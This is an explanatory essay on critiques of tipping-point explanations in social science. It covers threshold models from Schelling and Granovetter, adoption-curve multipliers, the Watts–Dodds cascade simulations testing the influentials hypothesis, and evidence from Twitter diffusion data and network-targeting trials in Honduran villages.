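# Skeptical critiques of tipping-point explanations in social science

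## What does a tipping-point explanation claim?

A tipping point, in the social sciences, is a threshold past which self-reinforcing change carries a group to a different, lasting state. In a tipping-point explanation, a small event pushes the group past that threshold. A few families move away, for example, a few people buy a new gadget, or a city cleans the graffiti off its trains. Writers have explained segregation, fashions, falling crime, revolutions and the spread of electric cars in this way. These explanations are attractive because they account for a large result with a small cause, but that also makes them suspect. Few critics doubt that people copy, reassure and pressure one another, but they question whether this ordinary influence usually produces a threshold, and whether anyone looking back at a sudden change can tell if it did.

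### From white flight to a bestseller

The term "tipping point" comes from research on housing. In 1957 the political scientist Morton Grodzins described in *Scientific American* how white residents who tolerated a few Black neighbours began to move out once the Black share of a building or district passed a critical level, which he called the "tip point". *Tipping point* (Nerlich, 2022), a short history of the term, quotes the passage in which he says this level "varies from city to city and from neighborhood to neighborhood".

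The economist Thomas Schelling turned the observation into models in the 1970s. The best known is a checkerboard whose pieces represent residents, who move when too few of their neighbours resemble them. In *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) trace this design to Sakoda, before Schelling. The board can separate sharply even if every resident would be content in a mixed area and only prefers not to be in the minority. Schelling also noted that the average resident's preferences do not determine the tipping share. It depends on how tolerance varies across residents, the starting mix and the rules by which people move. Later critics objected that the model leaves out the housing rules, financial discrimination and wealth gaps that kept American cities segregated. Researchers still dispute whether neighbourhood data show tipping.

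In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter generalized the idea without using the phrase. In his model, each person adopts something once a certain share of others have adopted it, and this threshold varies from person to person. In a riot, for example, one person will throw a stone unprompted, while another joins only when most of the crowd is already throwing. A small change in the distribution of thresholds can turn a scuffle into a riot, even if average preferences stay the same.

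Malcolm Gladwell, a journalist, popularised the idea in *The Tipping Point* (2000). He defines a tipping point as the moment when an idea or behaviour "crosses a threshold, tips, and spreads like wildfire", and he likens the spread of products and messages to that of viruses. The book sets out three rules. The Law of the Few holds that a handful of people with unusual connections, knowledge or persuasive gifts are mostly responsible for starting a social epidemic. The Stickiness Factor is whatever makes a message memorable enough to act on. The Power of Context holds that behaviour responds strongly to small features of the surroundings, and Gladwell's main example is the fall of crime in New York in the 1990s. In Granovetter's model, by contrast, the outcome depends on how thresholds vary across the whole crowd, and even the first person to act needs no special gift.

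Academic use of the term rose after the book appeared, though the book may not have been the cause. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, searched a large database of journals for the years 1960 to 2016 and found 1,718 publications on tipping points. The annual count began to rise after 2000 and rose fast after 2004. At about that time, climate researchers began using the term for ice sheets and ocean currents. Researchers then brought it back to social science to look for "positive" social tipping points, at which a modest policy might set off a rapid switch to clean energy.

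### Three properties, and some lookalikes

The term's meaning drifted because so many people used it. Milkoreit and colleagues coded the definitions in 71 papers and found 23 distinct features, with no clear division by discipline. Lamberson and Page (2012), in *Tipping Points*, define the term formally as a discontinuity between the current and future states of a system. Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) give a more demanding definition, which requires three properties together, in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a synthesis of work on climate, ecosystems and societies.

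Self-reinforcing feedback must be strong enough that each unit of change produces at least one more. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, for example, the sound feeds itself above a certain volume setting, and the squeal continues until somebody intervenes. Threshold behaviour means that a small change in conditions causes a large change in kind, where the same small change earlier would have had little effect. Persistence means that the system does not return to its earlier state on its own after the push ends. A lake that fertiliser has turned murky usually stays murky when runoff falls back to the level at which the trouble began, and clearing it takes a much deeper cut. In societies, institutions, infrastructure and habit keep the new state in place, though often less firmly. For example, the users of a messaging platform can leave it if they leave together.

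Several ordinary kinds of change meet only one or two of these conditions but are still called tipping points. Speed causes the most confusion. When rain starts, people along a whole street open their umbrellas within seconds, but they are responding to the rain, not to each other, and they close the umbrellas when the rain stops. Krueger and colleagues hold that abruptness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tipping point. Slow change can qualify, since an ice sheet past its threshold may take millennia to collapse.

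An S-shaped curve of adoption, slow at first, then steep, then flat, is weaker evidence of a tipping point than it looks. Smartphone adoption followed such a curve, but Abrams and colleagues judge that it involved network feedback and lock-in without a sharp threshold. An S-curve appears whenever adoption dates cluster around some middle date. If most households happened to replace worn-out phones in the same few years, total adoption would form an S-curve even if no household had influenced another.

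Contagion also differs from tipping, because something can spread from person to person without causing lasting change. A yawn can spread through a meeting and have no effect five minutes later. Epidemiologists measure the strength of contagion with the reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects in a fully susceptible population. If that number is below 1, an outbreak dies out, even though each later patient caught the disease from someone else.

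A large change does not necessarily involve a tipping point either. A snowstorm can close every school in a region, but its cause is also large, and the schools reopen afterward.

### The adoption curve

A simple diagram makes the difference between amplification and tipping exact. Let r be the share of a group that has already adopted something, and let F(r) be the share who want to adopt when they see that r have done so. In Granovetter's terms, F(r) counts everyone whose individual threshold is r or lower. If 20 percent have adopted and 26 percent now want to, adoption grows. If 20 percent have adopted and only 15 percent want to, some give it up. The group settles where the two shares agree:

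F(r) = r

On a graph, these resting points are the places where the adoption curve F crosses the diagonal.

What a push does depends on how steep the curve is at the resting point. The response slope, s, is the number of further people in a hundred who adopt when the share already adopting rises by one point. A slope of 0.4 means that 0.4 percent of the group were waiting for just that extra point. Now suppose that a campaign brings in b points of the group directly and keeps them. They prompt s × b more to adopt, who prompt s² × b more, and so on. As long as s lies between 0 and 1, the additions shrink and have a finite sum:

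b + sb + s²b + s³b + … = b/(1 − s)

The same answer comes from finding where the group can settle. There, the total rise, x, must equal the direct push, b, plus the group's response to that rise, sx. Solving x = b + sx gives x = b/(1 − s).

If b = 1 point and s = 0.4, the rounds add 1, then 0.4, then 0.16, then 0.064, and the total approaches 1.67 points. In a town of 10,000, the campaign persuades 100 people directly and gains about 167 adopters in total. The ratio of the total effect to the direct effect, 1/(1 − s), is the social multiplier. If the campaign doubles to 2 points, the total also doubles, to 3.33. The response can be proportional even when influence is strong. At s = 0.9 the multiplier is 10, but doubling the push still doubles the effect, provided that the slope stays about the same over the range through which the group moves. If adopters put other people off, s is negative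 and the total effect is smaller than the direct effect. At s = −0.5, a 1-point push produces a total effect of two-thirds of a point.

If the slope is above 1, the sum no longer has a finite value and the resting point becomes unstable. With s = 1.5, a group that strays one point above the resting point moves to 1.5 points above it, then 2.25, then about 3.4. A group that strays one point below moves down by the same amounts. Abrams and colleagues express this with a "loop gain", the factor by which one trip round the feedback loop multiplies a disturbance. A single disturbance grows if the loop gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

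Adoption cannot grow forever, because the curve must flatten before everyone has adopted. Suppose the curve crosses the diagonal at 10, 30 and 80 percent, with a slope below 1 at 10 and 80 and above 1 at 30. If a campaign raises adoption to 25 percent, adoption falls back to 10 percent after the campaign ends. A campaign that reaches 35 percent can stop there, because adoption will continue rising to 80 percent and stay at that level. This case meets the strict definition because it has feedback in the steep part of the curve, a threshold at 30 percent, and a persistent state at 80 percent.

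A lasting push can cause the same jump in a different way, by raising the whole curve until the two lower crossings meet and disappear. The only resting point left is then at the top. As the crossings approach each other, the slope at the group's current resting point rises towards 1 and the multiplier grows without limit. A group about to tip in this way should therefore already be responding disproportionately to small pushes.

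Much therefore depends on the value of s, which tipping-point explanations seldom report. Evidence that people influence one another shows that s is above zero. Krueger and colleagues cite research on Californian households which found that one more rooftop solar installation raises the probability of another by nearly one percentage point. This is a real peer effect, but an ordinary multiplier would also produce it, and it does not by itself show that the slope exceeds 1 anywhere on the curve.

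### The dispute over the term

The political scientist Manjana Milkoreit argued in a 2023 article, *Social tipping points everywhere?*, that the term "tipping point" is overused. Krueger and colleagues summarise the complaint as being that the literature applies the term too liberally. In 2018, Milkoreit and colleagues had warned that the shared term may hide a difference in kind, since nobody had established that a financial market and a lake tip by the same mechanism.

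Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, doubt that the concept of a tipping point can offer much insight when it covers ocean circulation, social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste. They also object to the word "point" because it implies a unique threshold even where nobody has shown one. Their example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. In at least some climate models, it collapses in some runs and survives in others under identical emissions, so no fixed level of warming separates the two outcomes.

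Kopp and colleagues' objection to social tipping points is more historical. Changes that look abrupt often grow out of large and small events spread over decades, so crediting only the last event leaves out the others. They do accept that rapid shifts in the adoption of electric cars, or in beliefs about what is possible, deserve study. They ask authors to say separately whether a change was abrupt, whether it was irreversible and whether it amplified itself.

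The 2026 synthesis, co-written by Milkoreit, answers such criticism by tightening the definition. If one of the three properties is weak or absent, it calls the change an important transition rather than a tipping point. It partly accepts the objection to single points, arguing that thresholds depend on several conditions at once. For electric cars it lists six: the price gap with petrol cars, the density of chargers, battery range, social influence, policy incentives and the price of petrol. If petrol is expensive and incentives are generous, adoption may tip even where chargers are scarce.

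This is more realistic than a single critical share, but it is harder to refute. If adoption fails to take off at the predicted price, a defender can attribute the failure to any of the other five conditions. The criteria are also looser in places. Abrams and colleagues recommend placing systems on a spectrum of tipping behaviour, and they rate thresholds as weakest in social systems, where people can anticipate a threshold and shift it. Their summary table gives "S-curve" as the evidence of threshold behaviour for electric cars, although adoption can follow an S-curve without a threshold.

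Krueger and colleagues, in a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, doubt that any one list of properties will fit every field. Across their eleven cases, abruptness, irreversibility and hysteresis (where a change reverses along a different path from the one it took) do not typically occur together. Abrams and colleagues use freezing water to illustrate hysteresis, because water can stay liquid below 0°C while ice melts at exactly 0°C, whereas Krueger and colleagues use it as an example of abrupt change that can be fully reversible. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but the stricter definition helps the sceptics because it requires an author who says that a society tipped to give evidence for each property.

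### The claims that critics attack

A tipping-point explanation of a particular event bundles four claims, and any of them can fail while others stand.

A tipping-point explanation identifies who started the change. In his Law of the Few, Gladwell attributes it to exceptional people. But if any handful of ordinary people could have pushed the group past its threshold, knowing that a well-connected person went first explains very little.

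A tipping-point explanation claims that a threshold exists, meaning that the slope of the adoption curve exceeds 1 somewhere. The slope may stay below 1 everywhere if people differ widely in what would move them to adopt, or if adoption provokes resistance. A small push of size b then raises adoption by b/(1 − s), where s is the slope, without tipping the group.

A tipping-point explanation implies that the group was near the threshold when the push came, which affects how much credit the push deserves. Lamberson and Page call a tip direct when a gradual change in one variable leads to a jump in that same variable, and contextual when the jump is in another variable. They argue that contextual tips often make direct tips possible, as when human rights in a state deteriorate until an uprising could happen. The protest just before the uprising may explain its timing, but the years of deterioration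 explain why a protest was enough to start it.

A tipping-point explanation also claims that the evidence can distinguish tipping from other explanations. A sudden rise on a graph is consistent with a threshold, but also with an outside cause that reached everyone at once, or with separate decisions that happened to fall close together. Researchers need years of data from after the change to show that it persisted. Data from before the change help to show a threshold, including data on pushes of similar size that failed, which people seldom record. *Social tipping points and adaptation limits*, a paper on how societies adapt to climate change, describes most of the discussion in its field as "conceptual or anecdotal". A critic who raises this objection can accept that the group may well have tipped and dispute only whether anyone has the data to know.

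## In simulations, do highly influential people start the large cascades?

The idea that a few well-placed people spread a change to everyone else is much older than Gladwell's book. It goes back to a study of how voters in Erie County, Ohio, made up their minds in the 1940 presidential election. *The Women Who Proposed Two-Step Flow* (Herrero, 2025) quotes a 1943 memorandum by Helen Schneider, a graduate student who was working through the interviews at Columbia University. She told the project's director, Paul Lazarsfeld, that most voters who explained a change of opinion said a relative, friend or colleague had convinced them.

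Lazarsfeld and his co-authors proposed in *The People's Choice* (1944) that ideas often flow from radio and print to "opinion leaders", and from them to less active people. The Columbia researchers then interviewed more than 700 women in Decatur, Illinois, to trace who influenced whom. Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld set out the full theory, the two-step flow, in *Personal Influence* (1955). Katz reviewed the follow-up studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined".

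Katz and Lazarsfeld used "opinion leader" to mean someone likely to influence others in their "immediate environment", such as a colleague whom everyone in the office asks about cars, rather than a celebrity or the head of an organisation. Such a person can sway a dozen acquaintances without affecting which cars people buy nationally. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) argued that the two-step flow theory does not explain how this local influence produces change across a whole society. They used the term "influentials hypothesis" for the stronger claim that a minority who influence unusually many of their peers are important in forming public opinion.

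### Ten thousand simulated people

Watts and Dodds tested the hypothesis with a computer model. Each of 10,000 simulated people faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to adopt a new product, and has ties to a few others whom the program picks at random. The researchers set the average number of ties, but the number varies from person to person. Influence runs both ways along a tie, so a person who can influence many others can also be influenced by many others. They defined an influential as anyone in the top 10 percent by the number of people they influence directly. They also tried other cut-offs and reached much the same conclusions.

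People in the model follow a threshold rule like Granovetter's, except that each person looks only at their own contacts, not the whole crowd. In the main runs the average threshold is 0.18, so a typical person adopts once at least 18 percent of their contacts have. At that threshold, someone with five contacts adopts after one of them does, because one in five is 20 percent, but someone with six contacts needs two adopters, because one in six is just under 17 percent.

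At the start nobody has adopted. The researchers make one randomly chosen person adopt, then apply the rule until no one else does. They call the resulting chain of adoptions a cascade, and a "global" one if it includes more than 1,000 people. They repeat this many times, each time with a new population and network, so that they can compare the average size of the cascades started by influentials and by ordinary people.

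### The cascade window

Whether a global cascade can happen depends heavily on how many ties people have. Watts (2002) had already explained why in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Early in a cascade, almost nobody has two adopting contacts, so adoption can spread only through people who need just one. If everyone has a threshold of 0.18, meaning they adopt once at least 18% of their contacts have, these are the people with five ties or fewer. When enough of them are tied to one another, they form an easily influenced cluster that extends through the whole population. Once adoption reaches this cluster, it spreads throughout it. The more resistant people around the cluster then have several adopting contacts, so they adopt too. Watts and Dodds call the cluster a "critical mass", although that phrase more often means the share of committed people a group needs before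 the rest follow.

If people have too few ties, nearly everyone is easy to influence, but the network is split into small, separate groups and a cascade cannot spread beyond the group where it began. If people have too many ties, the network would let a cascade reach everyone, but one adopting contact is too small a fraction of most people's contacts to persuade them. In a random network with an average of 3 ties per person, about 92 percent of people have five ties or fewer, compared with only 19 percent when the average is 8. Global cascades can happen only in the range between too few ties and too many, which Watts calls the cascade window.

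The edges of the window follow from a short calculation. Imagine following one tie from an adopter to a contact. A person with k ties is k times as likely to be at the other end as a person with one, and has k − 1 further ties along which to pass the adoption on. Adoption gets through only if that person has five ties or fewer. If z is the average number of ties and p(k) is the share of people who have k of them, then each tie along which adoption arrives leads, on average, to this many onward ties:

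R = [2 × 1 × p(2) + 3 × 2 × p(3) + 4 × 3 × p(4) + 5 × 4 × p(5)] / z

A global cascade is possible when R is above 1, for the same reason that a disturbance grows when the loop gain is above 1. In a random network, R is 0.98 at an average of 1 tie per person, 1.94 at 3 ties, 0.91 at 6 and 0.34 at 8. Global cascades are therefore possible when the average is between just over 1 tie and a little under 6. In Watts's simulations, which used networks of limited size, the upper limit was slightly higher, at about 6.1.

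The threshold matters as much as the number of ties. If people wait until more than a quarter of their contacts have adopted, R stays below 1 at every density, and a single starter in a large random network cannot set off a large cascade. Watts and Dodds chose a threshold of 0.18 because it allows cascades, which they needed in order to study who starts them. They had little evidence about real thresholds, but they cite a laboratory game in which players tried to anticipate the majority choice of a group of 24. A threshold of one half described the players' behaviour well. That figure may not apply to buying a phone or joining a protest, however, because one half is a natural cut-off when the aim is to match a majority.

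### How much an influential starter adds

Watts and Dodds found that global cascades happen only inside the window, where almost anyone can start one. When people have 3 ties on average, an influential directly reaches about 6 people. Yet the cascades that influentials start are barely larger than average.

The reason lies in the size of the easily influenced cluster. A starter with k ties fails only if none of their contacts belongs to it. If the cluster contains a share S of the population, Watts gives the chance of setting off a global cascade as approximately

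1 − (1 − S)^k

If half the population belongs to the cluster, a starter with 3 ties succeeds 88 percent of the time and a starter with 6 ties succeeds 98 percent of the time. An influential person has little room to do better because an ordinary person nearly always succeeds. If only 1 percent belongs to the cluster, the chances are about 3 percent and 6 percent, so doubling the ties almost doubles the chance. Having more ties helps most near the edges of the window, where cascades are only just possible.

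The 2007 simulations fit this reasoning. Near both edges, influentials started clearly larger cascades than other people did. Watts and Dodds also applied a stricter test, which was whether an influential who directly reaches twice as many people as average, for example, starts cascades at least twice as large. In the basic model, influentials passed this test only in one narrow strip near the upper edge. Everywhere else, their advantage was smaller than their direct reach would suggest.

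Influentials could still matter by passing a change on early, even if somebody else began it. To check this, Watts and Dodds recorded how influential the adopters were at each stage of the global cascades. Early adopters had more influence than average in a sparse network, where people had an average of 1.5 ties, and less than average in a dense one, where they had 5.75. In both networks, they had less influence than the average influential. Each additional tie lets a person reach one more contact, but under the threshold rule it also makes one adopting contact count for less. The typical early adopter therefore has as many ties as a person can have while still being easy to persuade. Watts and Dodds conclude that large changes of opinion in the model come from "easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people".

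Watts and Dodds say their simulations give the influentials hypothesis mixed support. Influentials are neither necessary nor sufficient for a large cascade, but they start larger ones on average. A marketer might still want to recruit them if finding and recruiting them were inexpensive, but the model leaves out those costs.

### Changing the assumptions

Much of this could follow from how Watts and Dodds built the model. Nobody in it has a huge number of ties, the network has no families or workplaces, and the threshold rule makes well-connected people hard to persuade. Watts and Dodds changed each of these assumptions in turn.

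Watts and Dodds first allowed much greater inequality in influence. In the basic network, with an average of 3 ties, the most influential of the 10,000 people directly influences 12 others. In the unequal version, with the same average, that person influences 119. Watts and Dodds call such people "hyperinfluentials" and assume that their influence over each contact does not weaken as the number of contacts grows, which favours the influentials hypothesis. This version gave the hypothesis its strongest support in the paper. At the lower edge of the window, the top 10 percent started cascades more than 10 times as large as average, although they directly reached only about six times as many people. Their effect also exceeded their direct reach over a wider range of densities than before.

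But even the cascades that the top 10 percent started in the unequal network were smaller, on average, than those that ordinary people started in the equal network. The window was also slightly narrower in the unequal network. When a few people hold a large share of the ties, easily influenced people have fewer and cannot spread a change as far. Watts had already found in 2002 that unequal ties make global cascades harder to start. He also found that unequal thresholds make them easier to start, because someone with a low threshold can be well connected and still easy to persuade. Watts and Dodds doubted that hyperinfluentials exist. They knew of no study that had shown one person directly influencing more than 100 others, excluding mass media and widely read blogs, which they considered a different kind of influence.

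Next they put people into groups. In "integrated" networks, people are as likely to be tied to a given member of a neighbouring group as to a given member of their own. In "concentrated" networks, they have at least as many ties inside their own group as to all the neighbouring groups together. Global cascades were possible over a wider range of densities in both versions than in the random network, but influentials mattered even less. Their effect exceeded their direct reach only in a narrow range of low-density integrated networks. In some concentrated networks, influentials started smaller cascades than average people did, because they tended to belong to groups full of other influentials, who are hard to persuade.

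In *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, Watts and Dodds (2009) also started cascades with ten people at once, either a close-knit group or people scattered at random. In a purely random network, this choice does not change where the cascade window lies. In networks with groups, a close-knit ten could start global cascades even when the average person had ten times as many ties as the best-connected person who would adopt after one contact. Members of a group keep reinforcing one another, and together they can persuade a neighbouring group that none of them could have persuaded alone. The choice of starters can therefore matter a good deal because of how they connect to one another, and none of them needs to be exceptional.

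Finally, Watts and Dodds replaced the threshold rule with one from epidemic models, in which every contact with an adopter carries the same independent chance of passing the adoption on. Under this rule, people with more ties are easier to influence because each tie is another chance of catching the idea. The window no longer had an upper edge, and cascades became larger and more frequent as ties increased. Influentials had a smaller advantage as starters than under the threshold rule, because ordinary people now started large cascades too. Even for hyperinfluentials, this advantage never exceeded their direct reach. Hyperinfluentials mattered as carriers in sparse networks, where they made up the first two rounds of adopters.

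None of these versions covers a starter who is unusually convincing. Influentials in the model have more ties than other people, but each tie carries no more influence than anyone else's, whereas Gladwell's exceptional people include some who are unusually persuasive. *Influence of initiators on the tipping point in the extended Watts model* (2024) addresses part of this gap by giving the starters' contacts a different threshold from everyone else's, to represent factors such as credibility and expertise. A tipping point then depends on whether those contacts form a large connected cluster and whether the remaining people do. Persuasive starters can help in this model, but the wider network still limits their effect.

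Well-connected people may also hold a change back. In the preprint *Compounding Vulnerability*, Cachero (2026), an independent researcher, deleted the best-connected 10 percent of people from simulated networks of 2,000 in which ties were very unequal. At a threshold of 0.22, the average cascade grew from 0.86 percent of the network to 23.1 percent. In a separate test, Cachero kept the well-connected people but made them adopt as soon as one of their contacts did, and the average cascade reached 96.5 percent. The comparison suggests that well-connected people normally block cascades because one adopter is a small fraction of their contacts, but that they spread a change if they adopt easily. The blocking effect appeared only at thresholds between about 0.20 and 0.26, and it did not appear in random networks with more equal ties. At a threshold of 0.10, deleting the same people cut the average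 cascade from 90 percent to 43 percent. The study has not passed peer review, but its main mechanism is the one Watts described in 2002.

### Adding a little advertising

In all these models a change reaches people only through their contacts. Real people also see advertisements, read the news and use search engines. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels of advertising*, asked what happens to the best-connected starter when some of this external influence is present. In their simulation, a person who has not yet adopted does so in the next time step with probability

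α + β × (share of the person's contacts who have already adopted)

The constant α is the strength of external influence, which is the same for everyone at all times, and β is the strength of influence through the network. If α is 0.001, β is 0.2 and a quarter of someone's contacts have adopted, their chance of adopting is 0.001 + 0.05, or 5.1 percent. Adoption is permanent. To make the two strengths comparable, Rossman and Fisher measured each against a maximum, the value at which the whole network adopts within 100 steps in half of the trials.

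They compared a random starter with the most central person in the network, the one who most often lies on the shortest path between two others. Their main network has 1,000 people and a few very well-connected hubs, which should favour the hypothesis. They measured how long adoption took to reach half the population, which also favours the hypothesis because the central person's advantage is greatest on this measure.

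With no external influence (α = 0) and β at its maximum, adoption from the most central person reached half the network more than twice as fast as adoption from a random one. This advantage dropped steeply at the next value tested, where α was only 0.26 percent of its maximum, and had almost vanished above 3 percent. The same decline occurred in a "small-world" network, made up mostly of local ties with a few long-range ones, and in three networks taken from real records: emails at the Democratic National Committee, emails at the energy company Enron, and retweets and mentions among more than 500,000 Twitter accounts. At α = 0, the advantage was trivial in the small-world network but about tenfold in the email networks.

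Weak advertising has this effect because it keeps creating new starters. If α is 0.001 in a population of 1,000, about one person adopts unprompted in each time step. After ten steps the change is spreading from around ten additional places, and the position of the first adopter hardly matters any more. For the same reason, Rossman and Fisher suggest that companies and health agencies may do better to advertise broadly than to search for the perfect hub. (Fisher disclosed that he had since taken a job at Facebook, whose business the research indirectly addresses, and that the work was essentially complete before he interviewed there.)

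Their advice applies less strongly to a campaign that recruits several people. When Rossman and Fisher chose a set of starters for their joint position in the network, the set's advantage over as many random starters was only about a tenth as large as a single hub's advantage over one random starter. But the set's advantage held up better when they added external influence. A carefully chosen team might therefore keep a small advantage despite advertising, while a single carefully chosen person would not.

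The simulation has no thresholds, since each adopting contact adds the same amount to a person's chance of adopting. And because adopters never quit, a connected population eventually adopts in full whoever goes first. The simulation therefore measures how fast a change spreads and cannot show whether a hub could carry a group past a point that an ordinary starter would not reach. If people wait for several of their contacts to adopt first, a lone adopter who has seen an advertisement may persuade nobody. Rossman and Fisher also leave open how strong external influence is in any real case. They accept that a hub can matter when something spreads strictly through personal ties, as sexually transmitted diseases and the messages of clandestine cells do.

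They present their result as a return to Katz and Lazarsfeld's early two-step flow, in which many minor opinion leaders pick up ideas from the media and pass them to the few people around them. The idea of an opinion leader as a hub at the centre of the whole network came later.

### The thresholds that remain

Watts and Dodds compare a cascade to a forest fire, whose size depends on the conditions rather than on any exceptional property of the spark. When wind, heat, low humidity and a large supply of dry wood coincide, any spark is enough to start a great fire. Dodds made the same point about a match in Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced*: "If it had been raining, that same match wouldn't have had an effect."

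The simulated population has a tipping point even though a large cascade doesn't need an exceptional person to start it. Watts ran 1,000 trials at the upper edge of the window, in networks of 1,000 people. In nearly all of them the cascade died out after a few adoptions, but in one it reached almost the whole network, though nothing had distinguished the person who started it beforehand. Gladwell could give up his Law of the Few on this evidence and still hold that societies tip.

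Watts and Dodds assumed that each person has a threshold for adopting and that adopters stay adopters while the cascade runs, so their simulations are not evidence for these assumptions. They found that if people behave roughly this way, whether a change spreads usually depends on the structure of the network rather than on who adopts first.

Watts and Dodds acknowledged the same limit. They called their models "neither realistic nor exhaustive" and wrote that whether their results undermine or support the influentials hypothesis is "ultimately an empirical question". In 2007 nobody had mapped a large network of who influences whom. Field trials that recruit well-connected people test the hypothesis more directly than any simulation can. Watts and Dodds mainly asked that anyone who credits influentials with a change specify who influences whom, by what rule, and how large an effect would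 count as important.

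## Do field trials and online data show that influential people matter most?

By 2009, Twitter's public records gave researchers something close to the map of influence that nobody had when Watts and Dodds ran their simulations. The records showed who followed whom, and who posted which link and when. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) used them to test whether anyone could predict who would start large cascades. Watts co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on his simulations, but the data could have contradicted them.

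The team followed 74 million links that 1.6 million users introduced over two months. They counted it as influence when a follower later posted the same link, and they traced each chain of reposts to its end. Most links were never reposted. The average cascade contained 1.14 people, including the person who started it, so 100 posts led to about 14 reposts. A few links spread to thousands of people.

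Bakshy and colleagues then used data from each user's first month to predict the average size of their cascades in the second. They tried the number of followers, the number of accounts followed, how often the user tweeted, when the user joined and several measures of past success. Only the number of followers and how often those followers had reposted the user's links before improved the predictions. The model predicted that users with the highest values on both would get about 8.7 reposts per link.

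The predictions accounted for 98 percent of the variation in influence between groups of similar users, but 34 percent between individual users. Nearly all the large cascades came from people with many followers and a good record, but most such people didn't start one. A marketer who hires several hundred of them can expect roughly the average result, but the result of hiring just one is hard to predict.

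Paid raters scored the content of about 800 links for interest, emotional tone and whether they would share it. Links rated as more interesting had larger cascades on average, but adding the scores did not improve the predictions either. Bakshy and colleagues suggest that content seems to explain success because people usually study only the successes.

Bakshy and colleagues also worked out whom a marketer should pay, assuming each post costs one cent per follower. If finding people costs nothing, the least influential users give more than fifteen times as much influence per dollar as the most influential. Fairly ordinary users remain the best value even if finding and signing up each person costs $100. The most influential users become the best value only when that cost reaches about $1,000. These figures come from observing what users chose to post, and followers often share the tastes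 of the people they follow, so some of the measured influence may be shared taste. Passing on a link is also a much smaller step than changing one's vote or doctor. The researchers call their conclusions hypotheses for experiments to test.

### Broadcasts and chains

A link can reach 10,000 people because one celebrity posts it, or because it passes from friend to friend for many generations. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, measured the difference on about a billion cascades of news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter. Watts was again a co-author. Their measure is the average number of steps between two adopters, taken over every pair in the cascade. If n people are involved and everyone reposts directly from one source, the average is

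2 − 2/n

which is just under 2 however large the broadcast becomes. If 100 people instead form a single chain, each passing the link to the next, the average is about 34.

The typical cascade was again tiny, averaging 1.3 people. Of every 1.3 postings, 0.3 were reposts, so each posting prompted about 0.23 more on average. For growth to sustain itself, each posting must prompt at least one more on average. Goldstein, Watts and Goel (2012) had already found similar patterns in seven online settings, including games and communications platforms, in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks*.

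An average can hide rare successes, so Goel and colleagues looked separately at the 219,855 cascades with at least 100 adopters, about one in 4,000. Even image and video cascades with 10,000 or more reposts had a median score below 3, close to a pure broadcast. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, perhaps because few large accounts post them. Larger cascades were hardly more chain-like than smaller ones. The correlation between size and score was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and about zero for images and videos. Goel and colleagues conclude that popularity depends mostly on the size of the largest broadcast.

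They also judge the popular notion of a tipping point "largely irrelevant" to the events they studied. If content either died out or crossed a threshold and spread widely from person to person, large cascades should fall into two distinct types. Instead, they found nearly every mixture of broadcast and person-to-person sharing. In their simulations, the best match came from content that spreads weakly through a network where a few people have far more ties than most. A message that is dying out can still reach one of these hubs and get a new burst of readers. Even this model produced less variety than the real data.

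This does give accounts with huge followings a large role, but they act like television channels, which Watts and Dodds did not count as influentials. Such an account can reach ten million people directly, without relying on the message spreading from person to person.

### Choosing starters in Honduras

Experiments can separate influence from similarity, because the researchers decide who goes first. Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, mapped the friendships and family ties of 5,773 people in 32 Honduran villages. They then introduced multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water through 5 percent of the people in each village, chosen by one of three methods that were assigned to villages at random. For each product, nine villages started with randomly chosen people, nine with the people whom others named most often as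 contacts, and nine with friends of randomly chosen people.

The last method picks friends of randomly chosen people. It relies on the friendship paradox, the fact that your friends have, on average, more friends than you do. People with more friends can be on more people's lists, so the method favours the well connected without requiring a map of the network. In these villages, the friends were named 1.4 times as often as random starters, and the best-connected starters 2.2 times as often.

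Each starter received four tickets to give to people outside their household, who could exchange them at a local shop for the same product. Anyone who did so received four more tickets to pass on. Starting with the best-connected people gave no advantage for either product. For multivitamins, villagers redeemed 74.3 percent of the tickets when the starters were friends of random people, 66.2 percent when they were random people, and 61.0 percent when they were the best-connected people. For chlorine, the rate was around 55 percent under every method.

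The trial provides only limited evidence about influential people, for two reasons. First, every starter had four tickets, so someone with thirty friends could not hand out more than someone with five. The trial therefore mainly tested whether people acted on a popular person's recommendation, rather than whether a popular person can reach more people. Second, all three differences for multivitamins were statistically significant, but the test treated every ticket as independent, even those from the same village. Since they are not, and only nine villages received each treatment, the ranking is less certain than the percentages suggest.

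*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a later and much larger trial, involving 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited selected households monthly for 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and the care of young children. The researchers varied the share of households selected, from none to all, and whether they chose households at random or through friends. Two years after the first survey, they measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice across each village, including among people who received no visits.

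They mainly compare how many households each method must select for a village to do about as well as one where every household was selected. For example, in villages where every household was selected, 95.1 percent of people believed that a father should go with the mother to prenatal care. Random selection came close to this with 39 percent of households, and friend selection with 32 percent.

In the comparison based on how the researchers assigned the villages, friend selection did better than random selection on 34 of the 117 outcomes (29 percent) and needed 7.4 percentage points fewer households on average. In the comparison based on the visits households actually received, it did better on 93 outcomes (79 percent), but the average reduction fell to 2.9 points. Among the 33 outcomes that the teaching clearly improved in the households it reached, friend selection did better on 12 by assignment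 and 27 by visits received. The lower counts deserve more weight because randomisation does not protect a comparison based on visits received. Villages where health workers completed more of their visits may differ in other ways.

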